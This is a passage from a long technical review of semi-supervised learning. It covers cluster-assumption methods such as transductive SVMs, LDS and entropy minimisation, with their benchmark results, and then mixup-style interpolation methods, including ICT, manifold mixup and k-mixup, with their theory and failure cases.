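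| g50c | 8.32 | 8.32 | 5.80 | 5.62 | 17.30 |
| g10n | 9.36 | 9.36 | 9.82 | 9.72 | 30.64 |
| Coil20 | 24.64 | 6.43 | 17.56 | 4.86 | 6.20 |
| Text | 18.87 | 10.48 | 5.71 | 5.13 | 11.71 |
| Uspst | 23.18 | 16.92 | 17.61 | 15.79 | 21.30 |

On g50c, LDS removed 2.7 of the 3.3 percentage points of avoidable error. On g10n, it was only slightly worse than the standard SVM, but SVMlight's transductive SVM had an error rate of 14.36%, so breaking the assumption can still do harm. The manifold method's 30.64% error rate on g10n is harder to interpret. Labels that don't match the clusters can't fully explain it, because the method also did much worse than the standard SVM on g50c, where the cluster assumption holds. Such methods rely on data lying near a low-dimensional surface, which neither dataset does.

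The comparison favours LDS's competitors because Chapelle and Zien chose the other methods' settings by their error on the test points, which can't be done in practice. For LDS they used cross-validation, which repeatedly hides some of the labelled points and checks the predictions for them. On a set of artificial digits with ten labelled points, Chapelle and colleagues report an error rate of 15.6% for LDS with cross-validation, but 3.7% when they chose one of its settings by test error. Choosing settings by test error also makes the other methods look safer on g10n than they would be in real use. The path distance alone exactly matched the standard SVM on both constructed datasets, probably because the best setting on the test points was ρ = 0, which restores ordinary distances.

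g50c and g10n differ in their number of dimensions as well as in their labels. Grandvalet and Bengio ran a cleaner comparison by keeping the inputs the same and changing only the rule for labelling them. The inputs came from two bell-shaped clouds in 50 dimensions. In one version each cloud was a class. In the other, the class depended on which of the first two features was larger, which put the boundary through the middle of both clouds.

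When the labels followed the clusters, the experiments covered 75 combinations of cluster overlap, number of labelled points and number of unlabelled points. Logistic regression, a standard probability classifier, had an average error rate of 14.9% without the unlabelled points and 14.1% when it used them through entropy minimisation. With every point labelled, the error rate would have been 10.4%, so entropy minimisation achieved about a fifth of the reduction that the missing labels would have given. The proportional gain was largest when the clusters overlapped least.

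When the boundary cut through the clouds, this gain disappeared. Entropy minimisation performed almost the same as logistic regression without unlabelled points, because cross-validation set λ close to zero. A competing method that modelled each class as one cloud could not reduce the influence of the unlabelled points in this way, and its error rose steadily as more were added. The inputs were unchanged, so the different results must come from the relation between clusters and labels. The main advantage of constructed data is that it can isolate this cause.

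Cross-validation offers this protection only if there are enough labels. Grandvalet and Bengio had at least 50, but later tests with ten labels gave much less reassuring results.

### The 2006 benchmark

For their book, Chapelle and colleagues asked the contributors to run their algorithms on eight datasets, three of them constructed. To stop anyone from using knowledge of the subject, they disguised the data, for instance by shuffling the pixels of images. Most of the datasets had 1,500 points, and Chapelle and colleagues provided 12 selections of 10 labelled points and 12 of 100. Each algorithm had to classify the remaining points.

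Two of the constructed datasets, g241c and g241d, have 241 dimensions and contain bell-shaped clusters. g241c has two clusters, one per class. g241d has four, two per class, in an arrangement that the organisers intended to be potentially misleading. The two clusters of the first class are far apart, and each has a cluster of the second class close to it, so the data appear to form two groups that each contain both classes.

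The table shows the percentage error of selected methods. The cluster kernel runs a simple grouping algorithm many times and treats two points as more similar if they often end up in the same group. The spectral graph transducer links neighbouring points and divides the points in a way that cuts few links. Laplacian least squares penalises differences between predictions at neighbouring points.

| Method | g241c, 10 labels | g241c, 100 labels | g241d, 10 labels | g241d, 100 labels |
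|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 47.32 | 23.11 | 46.66 | 24.64 |
| Transductive SVM | 24.71 | 18.46 | 50.08 | 22.42 |
| LDS | 28.85 | 18.04 | 50.63 | 23.74 |
| Entropy minimisation | 47.36 | 20.97 | 45.81 | 25.36 |
| Cluster kernel | 48.28 | 13.49 | 42.05 | 4.95 |
| Spectral graph transducer | 22.76 | 17.41 | 18.64 | 9.11 |
| Laplacian least squares | 43.95 | 24.36 | 45.68 | 26.46 |

With ten labels on g241c, the standard SVM did little better than guessing, while the transductive SVM cut that error nearly in half. On g241d, the transductive SVM did no better than guessing. It probably put the boundary in the widest gap, between the two groups of clusters. Each side then contains one cluster of each class, so half of the points are misclassified. A hundred labels were enough to rule out this boundary, and the transductive SVM then did slightly better than the standard one.

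g241d doesn't violate the cluster assumption, because each of its four clusters contains a single class. The transductive SVM relies on more than that assumption, because it favours a boundary through the emptiest gap between clusters. The cluster kernel didn't have to choose a single gap, and its error rate with 100 labels was only 4.95%. That error rate also shows that there is a mistake somewhere in the published account. The book puts the centres of neighbouring clusters from opposite classes 2.5 standard deviations apart, which would make an error rate below about 10.6% impossible. The real distance was probably larger.

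Entropy minimisation gave no improvement on g241c with ten labels, although g241c satisfies the cluster assumption. Its settings, including λ, were chosen by cross-validation, which is unreliable with so few points. The transductive SVM used fixed settings and did far better on g241c, but it had no way to detect that g241d breaks the assumption.

The third constructed dataset, Digit1, consists of artificial images of the digit 1 that vary in position, tilt, thickness and the length of a small line at the base. The class depends on whether the digit leans left or right, so upright digits lie on the boundary. The organisers designed the data to have no pronounced clusters. With ten labels, the standard SVM had an error rate of 30.6%, and Laplacian least squares, which suits data on a smooth surface, had 5.4%. LDS had an error rate of 15.6%, about half that of the standard SVM, even though the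 data had no clear clusters. A gain from a low-density method is therefore weak evidence that a dataset satisfies the cluster assumption.

Chapelle and colleagues concluded that no algorithm was best on all the data, and recommended cluster-based methods for clustered data and manifold-based methods for data near a low-dimensional surface. The spectral graph transducer is an exception, because they classed it as manifold-based but it ranks first or second in every column of the table above.

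### How the same methods fare on real data

Constructed datasets can't show how often real data resemble g50c or g10n, because their designers decide how the labels relate to the clusters. Results on the benchmark's real datasets were mixed. With 100 labels, LDS reduced the standard SVM's error from 9.8% to 5.0% on handwritten digits and from 22.9% to 13.7% on photographs of objects. On electrical brain recordings of a person imagining left-hand or right-hand movements, it raised the error from 34.3% to 44.0%. On a protein task with 1,000 labels, no semi-supervised method in the comparison beat the standard SVM. These few datasets aren't a random sample of real problems, so counting gains and losses among them wouldn't give a reliable success rate.

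Text had been the strongest case for transductive SVMs. Joachims argues that documents on a topic form clusters because certain words often occur together. His web search for "pepper" with "salt" found about 3.5 million pages, compared with 248,000 for "pepper" with "physics", although "physics" was more common overall than "salt". Two documents about cooking may share no informative words but still be connected through a third that shares some with each.

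On the benchmark's text task, the transductive SVM reduced the error only from 26.5% to 24.5% with 100 labels. The task was to separate messages about IBM computers from messages in four other computing newsgroups. Chapelle and colleagues suspected the mixed second class was the problem, so they tried separating the IBM messages from a single other group. The error then fell from 12% with a standard SVM to 2% with a transductive one. They left the reason for further study, but the result suggests that how the classes are defined can matter as much as the kind of data.

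Grandvalet and Bengio found a case where the most obvious groups in the data had little to do with the labels. They trained classifiers to recognise seven facial expressions in 375 photographs, with a tenth of them labelled. There were several photographs of each person, with different expressions. A method that spreads labels between similar images was wrong 63.8% of the time, even with its settings chosen on the test images, and copying the label of the most similar labelled image was wrong 63.1% of the time. Their explanation is that such methods tend to match the person instead of the expression. A classifier that ignored the unlabelled images had an error rate of 53.6%. Entropy minimisation reduced this to 52.0%, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

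## The argument for interpolating between clusters

Transductive SVMs and entropy minimisation use unlabelled points one at a time, keeping the decision boundary away from each. Interpolation consistency training (ICT) uses them in pairs and trains the model on inputs between the two. Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* that this moves the boundary into low-density regions.

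### Moving towards another example

ICT is a form of consistency training, which penalises a model when perturbing an unlabelled input changes the model's prediction. A perturbation is most useful when it moves the input across the decision boundary, because the penalty then pushes the boundary away from the original input.

The simplest perturbation is random noise, but in many dimensions noise rarely moves an input far towards the boundary. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If the boundary is nearly flat close to an image, a random step typically moves the image towards or away from it by about 1/55 of the step's length, since √3,072 is about 55. An earlier method, virtual adversarial training, searches for the small perturbation that changes the prediction most, which requires an extra gradient computation.

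ICT instead moves each unlabelled point towards another chosen at random. The two points may lie in the same cluster, in different clusters of the same class, or in clusters of different classes, and Verma and colleagues argue that the last case is the most likely. If one of the points is near the boundary, the line to the other then probably crosses a low-density region and ends in another class's cluster, so it is a good direction in which to move the boundary.

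They also claim that pairs from different clusters of the same class are rare if every class has a similar number of clusters. This is wrong. With K classes of c equally common clusters each, a random pair comes from the same cluster with probability 1/(Kc), from different clusters of one class with probability (c − 1)/(Kc), and from different classes with probability 1 − 1/K.

| Classes | Clusters per class | Same cluster | Same class, different cluster | Different classes |
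|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 10 | 4 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 90% |

If two equal-sized classes each have four equal-sized clusters, more than a third of random pairs join different clusters of the same class. Such pairs become rare when there are many classes. Unequal class sizes also weaken the argument. If one of two classes has 90% of the data, only 18% of random pairs contain both classes (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The argument therefore suits CIFAR-10 better than a medical screening dataset in which nearly everyone is healthy.

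### The algorithm

ICT keeps two copies of a neural network, a student that learns by gradient descent and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the usual loss on a batch of labelled examples.
2. Draw two batches of unlabelled inputs, pair them up, and let the teacher predict class probabilities for both members of each pair.
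3. Draw a mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and use it to average the two inputs and the teacher's two predictions.
4. Penalise the squared difference between the student's prediction at the mixed input and the averaged prediction.
5. Update the student, then set each teacher weight to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's.

If f is the student, g the teacher, and u₁ and u₂ the two unlabelled inputs, the total loss is

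labelled loss + w × average of [f(λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂) − λg(u₁) − (1 − λ)g(u₂)]²

For example, if the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.2 for the other, and λ = 0.7, the student's target at the mixed image is 0.69. The weight w starts at zero and rises over the first quarter of training, so the teacher's poor early predictions have little influence. The labelled examples are essential because a model that predicted the same probabilities everywhere would have no consistency penalty.

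### What the experiments showed

Verma and colleagues first demonstrated ICT on two moons, a toy dataset of interlocking crescents, with three labelled points per class and many unlabelled ones. A small network trained only on the labelled points learned a boundary that did not fit the shape of the crescents, while training with ICT produced a boundary that followed the gap between them.

They then tested ICT on CIFAR-10 with a 13-layer network. The table shows the percentage of test images that were misclassified. "Mean teacher" is an earlier method that combines an averaged teacher with random perturbations.

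| Method | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, labelled images only | 39.95 | 31.16 | 21.75 |
| Mixup, labelled images only | 36.48 | 26.24 | 19.67 |
| Mean teacher | 21.55 | 15.73 | 12.31 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 15.58 | 11.02 | 9.05 |
| ICT | 15.48 | 9.26 | 7.29 |
| ICT without the averaged teacher | 19.56 | 14.35 | 11.19 |
| ICT without mixup on labelled images | 14.86 | 9.02 | 8.23 |

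These were leading results in 2019. Removing the averaged teacher raised the error by about four to five percentage points, so interpolation wasn't the only cause of the gain. Even without the teacher, ICT had a lower error rate than the mean teacher at every label count. Mixing the labelled images as well made a clear difference only with 4,000 labels.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ICT had an error rate of 4.78% with 250 labels and 3.89% with 1,000. The mean teacher had 4.35% and 3.95%, so interpolation gave no clear advantage over random perturbations on this dataset. For both datasets, Verma and colleagues chose settings on a separate labelled set, as is usual, with 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for SVHN. Someone with only 1,000 labels in total couldn't have tuned the method this way.

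ICT worked on CIFAR-10, but that result doesn't confirm the three-case argument. Confirming it would require measuring how often the lines between images cross low-density regions and whether the lines that do cross them account for the gain.

### A gradual change can be in the right place and too slow

ICT and mixup both push predictions to change in a straight line between two examples. A one-dimensional case shows how this can place the boundary correctly but give the wrong probabilities. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and 2. The true probability that an input at x belongs to the right-hand class is

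1 / (1 + e^(−4x))

Mixing the two centres gives a target of (x + 2)/4, a ramp that rises from 0 at the left centre to 1 at the right. The ramp and the true probability are both 0.5 at the boundary, x = 0. At x = 1, the true probability is 0.982, but the ramp gives 0.75. This point is in a populated region, one standard deviation from the right-hand centre, and about 16% of the right-hand class lies to its left.

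In practice, mixup also mixes points other than the centres, including pairs from the same class. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that a sufficiently flexible model minimises the mixup loss by predicting, at each input, the average soft label of the mixed examples at that input. For the two bell curves with uniform mixing weights, that average is about 0.81 at x = 1, which is closer to the true probability than the ramp but still far too low. Smaller values of α bring it nearer to 0.98 because they keep most mixed examples close to real ones. Ordinary training often makes neural networks overconfident, so a method that lowers confidence can still improve calibration.

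The boundary is correct here only because the two classes are mirror images. In the earlier example from Ben-David and colleagues, where one bell curve is twice as wide as the other, mixing the centres puts the boundary halfway between them. That boundary misclassifies 9.1% of points, compared with 8.5% for the best boundary and 10.7% for the lowest-density one.

If inputs never fall between the two clusters, no data can show whether the class probability should change gradually or suddenly there. The cluster assumption and low-density separation both allow a gradual change, but neither implies it, so the argument for it has to rest on how it affects what the model learns about real inputs.

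### What mixing penalises

One way to study that effect is to rewrite the mixup loss as ordinary training plus extra terms. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved that mixup is equivalent to training on altered data with random perturbations. The altered data are

new input = x̄ + θ(x − x̄)

new label = ȳ + θ(y − ȳ)

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and label in the training set, and θ is the average of the larger mixing weight in each pair. With uniform weights θ = 0.75, so every input moves a quarter of the way towards the average input. In the example of the two bell curves, the right-hand centre moves from 2 to 1.5 and its label falls from 1 to 0.875, exactly the ramp's value at 1.5. Softening labels in this way is an established technique called label smoothing.

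The perturbations average zero, but those of the input and label are linked. When an input moves towards the other class, its label usually does too. Carratino and colleagues approximated the loss with a second-order expansion, which describes a function near a point by its slope and curvature. One term pulls the model's slope at each point towards a value close to the slope of a straight-line fit to the whole dataset, whereas random noise on the inputs alone would pull it towards zero. Mixup has no effect on a model that is itself a straight line fitted by least squares.

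Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, derived a simpler expansion around the original examples:

mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

- R₁ depends on the slope from each example towards the average input, multiplied by the error in the model's prediction.
- R₂ penalises the squared slope in the directions in which the data vary. With two classes, it is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so it is strongest where the model is uncertain.
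- R₃ depends on the curvature, again multiplied by the prediction error.

The strength of the penalty depends on α, and reducing α from 1 to 0.1 cuts the coefficient of R₂ to a quarter. For logistic regression that fits its training data, Zhang and colleagues proved that minimising this approximate loss also limits the approximate loss under small worst-case changes to the inputs. This helps explain why mixup gives some protection against simple adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to cause a mistake.

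Zhang and colleagues found that their approximation behaved much like real mixup on two moons, and Carratino and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 after dropping the curvature term, which made training unstable. These approximations explain why mixup makes a model smoother, but not why mixing across a void between clusters would be especially useful. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the other examples affect the penalties only through their mean and covariance, which measures how the features vary together. Two tight clusters and a single broad cloud can have the same mean and covariance, and would then give the same penalties at the same point.

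For ICT, Verma and colleagues obtained an expansion with no penalty on the slope itself. Its leading term, before squaring, is

½ λ(1 − λ) × (curvature along the line) × (distance between the points)²

A straight line incurs no penalty, however steep it is, because it has no curvature. They argue that slopes stay small anyway when predictions are confident, because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little as the network's raw output changes. ICT should therefore work best when the model is confident about the unlabelled points. In a simulation on the two-moons dataset, ICT did worse when they deliberately lowered that confidence, as predicted.

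### When mixing finds a better boundary

Chidambaram and colleagues studied the whole line between two examples instead of only the area near each one. They proved that the best mixup classifier assigns a point to class A if every line between examples that passes through the point has an end in class A and the point is always nearer to that end. The region assigned to A can then extend up to halfway to the nearest other class.

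Interpolating between clusters can make the boundary follow the shape of the data more closely. On a well-separated version of the two moons dataset, an ordinary two-layer network divided the classes almost entirely by horizontal position. With mixup, the same network learned a strongly curved boundary. Mixing lets points all along both crescents influence the boundary, while ordinary training can stop improving it once a simpler line separates the classes.

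Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, proved that Mixup can help find the best flat boundary. Their two classes are bell-shaped clouds of identical shape on opposite sides of the origin. The best boundary depends on the clouds' shape as well as the positions of their centres, so if the clouds are long and tilted, the boundary usually has to tilt too. When the clouds are far apart relative to their width, ordinary logistic regression can separate the training examples perfectly and settles on the boundary with the widest margin, which is largely unaffected by the tilt. Logistic regression learns the correct angle only from stray points between the clouds, and these become exponentially rarer as the clouds tighten.

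Oh and Yun measured the separation by a number κ, where doubling κ halves the variance of each cloud. The number of examples needed to find nearly the right angle grows exponentially with κ under ordinary training, but only in proportion to κ² with mixup. The practical gain may be small, however, because when the clouds are very far apart, even a boundary at the wrong angle makes hardly any mistakes. Mixing methods that combine parts of two inputs with a mask, such as CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, can converge to the wrong boundary in the same setting.

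Mixup does not always change the decision boundary. Chidambaram and colleagues studied linear classifiers on data drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with far more dimensions than examples. With 100 examples and more than about 4,700 dimensions, mixup and ordinary training produce the same boundary with at least 98% probability.

Long training can also reverse the benefit. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes a U-shaped curve on many datasets, in which models trained with mixup improve at first and then get worse. One theory is that the model learns the reliable patterns early and later fits noise in the mixed labels. The labels are noisy because different pairs can produce nearly the same mixed input with different soft labels, as happens at x = 1 in the example of the two bell curves.

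### When a mixed point lands in another cluster

Mixing can fail even when the cluster assumption and low-density separation both hold exactly. Suppose three clusters, each containing a single class, lie in a row in the order A, B, A, with empty space between them. Mixing a point from the left cluster with one from the right in roughly equal parts gives an input that is labelled 100% A but lies among the real examples of B. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named this problem manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*.

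The harm depends on how common each cluster is, and a rare class between two common clusters is especially vulnerable. Suppose class A has two tight clusters at 0 and 2, class B is spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2, and the mixing weights are uniform. If the three clusters are equally common, the mixed examples that land inside B have an average soft label of about 77% B, so a flexible model still classifies B correctly. If each A cluster has 45% of the data and B has 10%, the average falls to about 32% B, and the model misclassifies the whole B cluster as A.

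Chidambaram and colleagues tested a version with three single points, at 0, 1 and 2, where the outer two belong to class A and the middle one does not. As α increases, the mixing weights concentrate around one half, so blends of the two outer points land near the middle one. Of the nine possible ordered pairs, two join the outer points and one pairs the middle point with itself, so the soft label there should approach two-thirds A. A two-layer network trained with mixup gave the middle point a 0.156 probability of being in class A at α = 1, 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128, so it misclassified that training point at both higher settings. Other arrangements cause the same failure at α = 1.

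If a cluster is curved, a line between two of its own points can also pass through another cluster. In the standard version of two moons, the tips of the upper crescent are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the line between them passes through the lower crescent at about (0.13, 0). The three-case argument for ICT doesn't cover this possibility. ICT still placed the decision boundary in the gap on that dataset, so a few such pairs needn't ruin the result.

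It is less clear how often intrusion harms training on images. Guo and colleagues show an equal blend of a handwritten 1 and 5 that looks like an 8. They found that mixup at its default setting did worse than ordinary training on four of eight image datasets. One of the four was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the error rose from 0.52% to 0.57%. They attributed such losses mainly to intrusion and proposed AdaMixUp, which trains two extra networks. One chooses a range of mixing weights for each pair, and the other is trained to distinguish mixed images from real ones, so that the first learns to avoid blends that look real. AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight datasets, including 3.52% on CIFAR-10, against 4.24% for mixup and 5.53% for ordinary training.

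Chidambaram and colleagues challenged this explanation. They proved that the best mixup classifier gets every training example right if no example lies on a line between two others, at least one of which has a different label from it. Real images are unlikely to line up exactly, so they also measured how close mixed images came to training images from a third class. In a sample of MNIST, none came closer than 11.4 units, and the distances were larger for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A network's output can change completely over that distance with a slope of less than 0.1 per unit, so the network can easily fit both images. Even at α = 1,024, when nearly every blend is half and half, mixup's accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point of ordinary training's.

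The weights that AdaMixUp learned also fit poorly with the intrusion explanation. On seven of the eight datasets, the average range was narrow and close to one half, such as 0.484 to 0.513 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it was about 0.50 to 0.51, nearly the same proportions as in the blend of 1 and 5 that illustrates intrusion. AdaMixUp may have helped for some other reason, such as training on the original images alongside the mixed ones. Because the ranges were so narrow, it gave the model almost no targets a quarter or three-quarters of the way between two images. Its gains therefore don't depend on training the model to change its predictions linearly across the empty region between clusters.

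*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes the simpler remedy of favouring pairs of points that are close together. The shorter lines between them are less likely to pass through a third cluster, but they also cross fewer of the empty regions between clusters.

### Mixing inside the network

Another remedy is to mix examples after the network has transformed them. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that picks a layer at random at each training step, possibly the input layer. The network processes two batches of examples up to that layer, averages their internal values and their labels with the same mixing weight, and passes the result through the remaining layers. The training signal then updates the whole network, including the layers before the mixing.

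These earlier layers can rearrange the data to avoid conflicts. With clusters labelled A, B and A, they can bring the two A clusters together so that no line between A examples passes through B. Verma and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible network can match every soft label exactly if the number of dimensions in the hidden layer is at least the number of classes minus one. Two classes need one dimension, with all of A at one point and all of B at another. Every class collapses to a single point when the layer has exactly the minimum number of dimensions, but with more, examples of the same class can still differ in directions that don't affect the prediction.

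Real networks move partway towards this arrangement. On MNIST, Verma and colleagues measured how far the hidden values of each class spread beyond their main direction. This spread totalled 78.7 with ordinary training, 66.9 with standard mixup and 41.0 with manifold mixup. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network had an error rate of 4.83% with ordinary training, 3.82% with standard mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup. *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning* (Cascante-Bonilla, Sekhon and Qi, 2021) reports that manifold mixup was more accurate than standard mixup in nine of ten combinations of network and dataset, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

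Mixing in a hidden layer doesn't always help. When Guo and colleagues moved AdaMixUp's mixing to the last hidden layer, its error rose from 3.52% to 4.94% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.97% to 22.21% on CIFAR-100. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) also notes conflicting findings about which layer is best. This version of AdaMixUp differs from manifold mixup in important ways, since it always mixed in the same late layer, rather than varying the layer from step to step, and had to tell mixed examples from real ones there. The success of manifold mixup is also only weak evidence about voids in the original data, because the network creates the clusters and voids in its hidden layers as it learns.

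### Other ways to treat the void

Mixup gives soft labels to inputs between clusters. Lawrence and Jordan, in *Semi-supervised Learning via Gaussian Processes*, instead assumed that no inputs occur there. Their model gives each input a hidden score. One class lies below −½, the other lies above ½, and between them is a "null category" that no example, labelled or unlabelled, can belong to. If the model's current estimate puts an unlabelled point in the null category, training either pushes the score out to one side or keeps both sides possible and increases the uncertainty. The boundary therefore moves to regions with few points, much as in a transductive SVM.

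Lawrence and Jordan tested the model on telling handwritten 3s from 5s. It did better than both a standard SVM and a transductive SVM when more than 2.5% of the examples had labels. It did worse than both when fewer did, because training sometimes produced a very poor setting for how quickly predictions could vary. The model still assigns a new input in the gap to one of the two real classes, since it gives the null category no probability at prediction time.

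A reject class lets a classifier assign an input to none of the known classes. In *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) added an extra output called "dustbin" to image classifiers. They took an image, found its nearest neighbour from another class in the network's feature space, and labelled the halfway blend of the two as dustbin. Mixup would label the same blend 50% for each class, which implies that the input belongs to one of the two, whereas the dustbin label implies that it belongs to no known class.

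Training on these blends barely affected accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which fell from 90.5% to 90.4%. The classifier rejected 1.6% of the test images, so the share it got wrong fell from 9.5% to 8.1%. But it rejected only 5.0% of images from unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, while a classifier whose dustbin examples were real images from those classes rejected 95.4% of them. With MNIST digits as the task and printed letters as the unfamiliar inputs, the rejection rates were 48.0% with blends and nearly 100% with real letters. The lines between known clusters cover only a small part of the empty space, and most unfamiliar images seem to fall elsewhere. A model can therefore learn to make uncertain predictions between its classes and still make confident ones for inputs unlike any of them.

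## Choosing which points to interpolate

Mixup pairs examples at random, so many of the lines between paired examples run from deep inside one cluster to deep inside another and may cross a third on the way. A method can avoid this by choosing pairs more carefully or by mixing unsuitable pairs less. *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* (Greenewald, Gu and colleagues, 2023) chooses pairs with optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one set of points onto another. The aim is to keep most mixing inside clusters and have the rest cross the gaps between clusters where those gaps are narrowest.

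### How k-mixup pairs examples

The method, k-mixup, has three steps:

1. Draw two random batches of k examples each.
2. Give every example in the first batch exactly one partner in the second, so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible.
3. Draw a mixing weight from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and use it to average the inputs and labels of each pair.

With k = 1 this is ordinary mixup. The pairing depends only on the inputs, not on the labels.

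Suppose cluster A covers 0 to 2 on a line and cluster B covers 10 to 12. The first batch is 0, 2 and 11, and the second is 1, 10 and 12. There are six possible pairings:

| Partners of 0, 2 and 11 | Total squared distance | Between-cluster pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 and 12 | 1 + 64 + 1 = 66 | 1 |
| 1, 12 and 10 | 1 + 100 + 1 = 102 | 1 |
| 10, 1 and 12 | 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 | 1 |
| 12, 1 and 10 | 144 + 1 + 1 = 146 | 1 |
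| 10, 12 and 1 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 3 |
| 12, 10 and 1 | 144 + 64 + 100 = 308 | 3 |

k-mixup uses the first. Two of its pairs stay within a cluster, and the third joins 2 and 10, which are on the facing edges of A and B. If each cluster is a class and the mixing weight is 0.7, the mixed points are 0.3 (all A), 4.4 (70% A and 30% B) and 11.3 (all B).

The between-cluster pair exists only because the first batch has one more A point than the second, so one A point must be paired with a B point. Pairing each point with its nearest neighbour in the other batch would match both 0 and 2 with 1, and no pair would connect the two clusters.

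Batches of k = 32 examples have about 10³⁵ possible pairings, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one in time proportional to k³. On CIFAR-10 with batches of this size, the pairing added about a second to each pass through the data, which took more than 30 seconds.

### How many pairs cross a void

Greenewald and colleagues assume that each cluster fits inside a ball and that the gaps between balls are at least as wide as the largest ball. They then count the between-cluster pairs by comparing how many points each batch has in each cluster. The number of pairs is half the sum of the differences, which in the example is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. If cluster i holds a share pᵢ of the data, it follows that

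expected share of between-cluster pairs ≤ Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / √(2k)

For ten equally common clusters, each term of the sum is 0.3, so the bound at k = 32 is 3/8, or 37.5%. The actual expected share under the same counting rule is about 29%, compared with 90% for random pairs. For two equally common clusters, the share falls from 50% at k = 1 to about 10% at k = 32.

The counting rule is wrong for some arrangements of clusters. Suppose three tight clusters lie at 0, 10 and 20, the first batch is {0, 10} and the second is {10, 20}. The rule predicts one between-cluster pair, with 0 joined to 20 and 10 to 10, for a total squared distance of 400. Joining 0 to 10 and 10 to 20 reduces the total to 200, so the best pairing has two between-cluster pairs. The 37.5% bound therefore requires clusters that are roughly the same distance from one another.

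This exception helps the method, because two short lines replace a long one through the middle cluster. In the earlier example, where a rare class B lies between two clusters of class A that each hold 45% of the data, 40.5% of random pairs join the two A clusters. With k = 32, only about 3% of pairs do.

Over a whole training run, k-mixup puts fewer mixed points in the voids between clusters than mixup does. Greenewald and colleagues note that the number of between-cluster pairs still grows with k, which they say gives the model more information about the voids. This is true of a single matching, which, with ten equal clusters, has an average of 0.9 such pairs at k = 1 and about nine at k = 32. But the matching at k = 32 replaces 32 random pairs, about 29 of which would have joined different clusters.

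Increasing k moves k-mixup from mixup towards ordinary training. It would become ordinary training if both batches contained the whole dataset, because every point would then be paired with itself. *Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching* (2026) studies more generally how the average pairing over random batches approaches the optimal pairing of two full distributions as k grows.

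### Where the mixed points land

A second theorem concerns the between-cluster pairs that remain. For two clusters with a gap D between them and a larger radius R, Greenewald and colleagues state that, with high probability and for large enough k, both ends of every between-cluster pair lie within

D × (1 + R²/D²)

of the other cluster. With a radius of 1 and a gap of 10, that is 10.1, while the far side of each cluster is 12 away. The pairs would then join only the facing edges, and nearly all their mixed points would fall in the void.

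The proof mistakenly uses R² for the most that rearranging a within-cluster pair could save. Two points in a ball of radius R can be 2R apart, so it should use 4R². With that correction, the distance in the example becomes 10.4, which still confines the ends to a narrow strip. The theorem gives little information when the radius equals the gap. If both are 1, the cluster extends from 1 to 3 away. The published formula allows distances up to 2, and the corrected one allows up to 5, which excludes no part of the cluster.

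Pairing points on the facing edges of two clusters also makes the labels inside the clusters more accurate. In the example with A from 0 to 2 and B from 10 to 12, mixup could pair 0 with 12. The mixed point at 2, where real A examples occur, would then be labeled 17% B. When k-mixup pairs 2 with 10, the label starts to change only at the edge of A. This would reduce the loss of confidence in populated regions that mixup causes, as described earlier.

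Mixing produces a gradual change of label across the gap between clusters only if the clusters also match the classes. If both clusters belong to one class, the pairs between them produce no soft labels. If one cluster contains two classes, some soft labels fall in a dense region. The theorem doesn't specify how large k must be. The code printed in the paper minimises total distance instead of total squared distance, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to that code.

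Greenewald and colleagues also proved that, for data on a smooth surface, nearly all mixed points lie close to the surface as the batch size k grows, because partners become close to each other. The bound on the typical distance between partners shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/d) on a d-dimensional surface. Halving the bound requires a batch four times as large in two dimensions and 1,024 times as large in ten, so batches of 16 or 32 may be far too small for this result to explain performance on images.

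k-mixup does remove one limitation of the expansions in the previous section. Its penalties depend on the mean and covariance of each point's likely partners instead of those of the whole dataset, so they can differ between two tight clusters and one broad cloud.

### Results on constructed data and images

At a fixed α, k-mixup moves inputs less than mixup does because the points it pairs are closer together. To compare the two fairly, Greenewald and colleagues raised α as k increased, keeping the average squared movement the same where possible. As a result, k-mixup blends its pairs more evenly than mixup does in these comparisons. The α values quoted for them below are those used for mixup.

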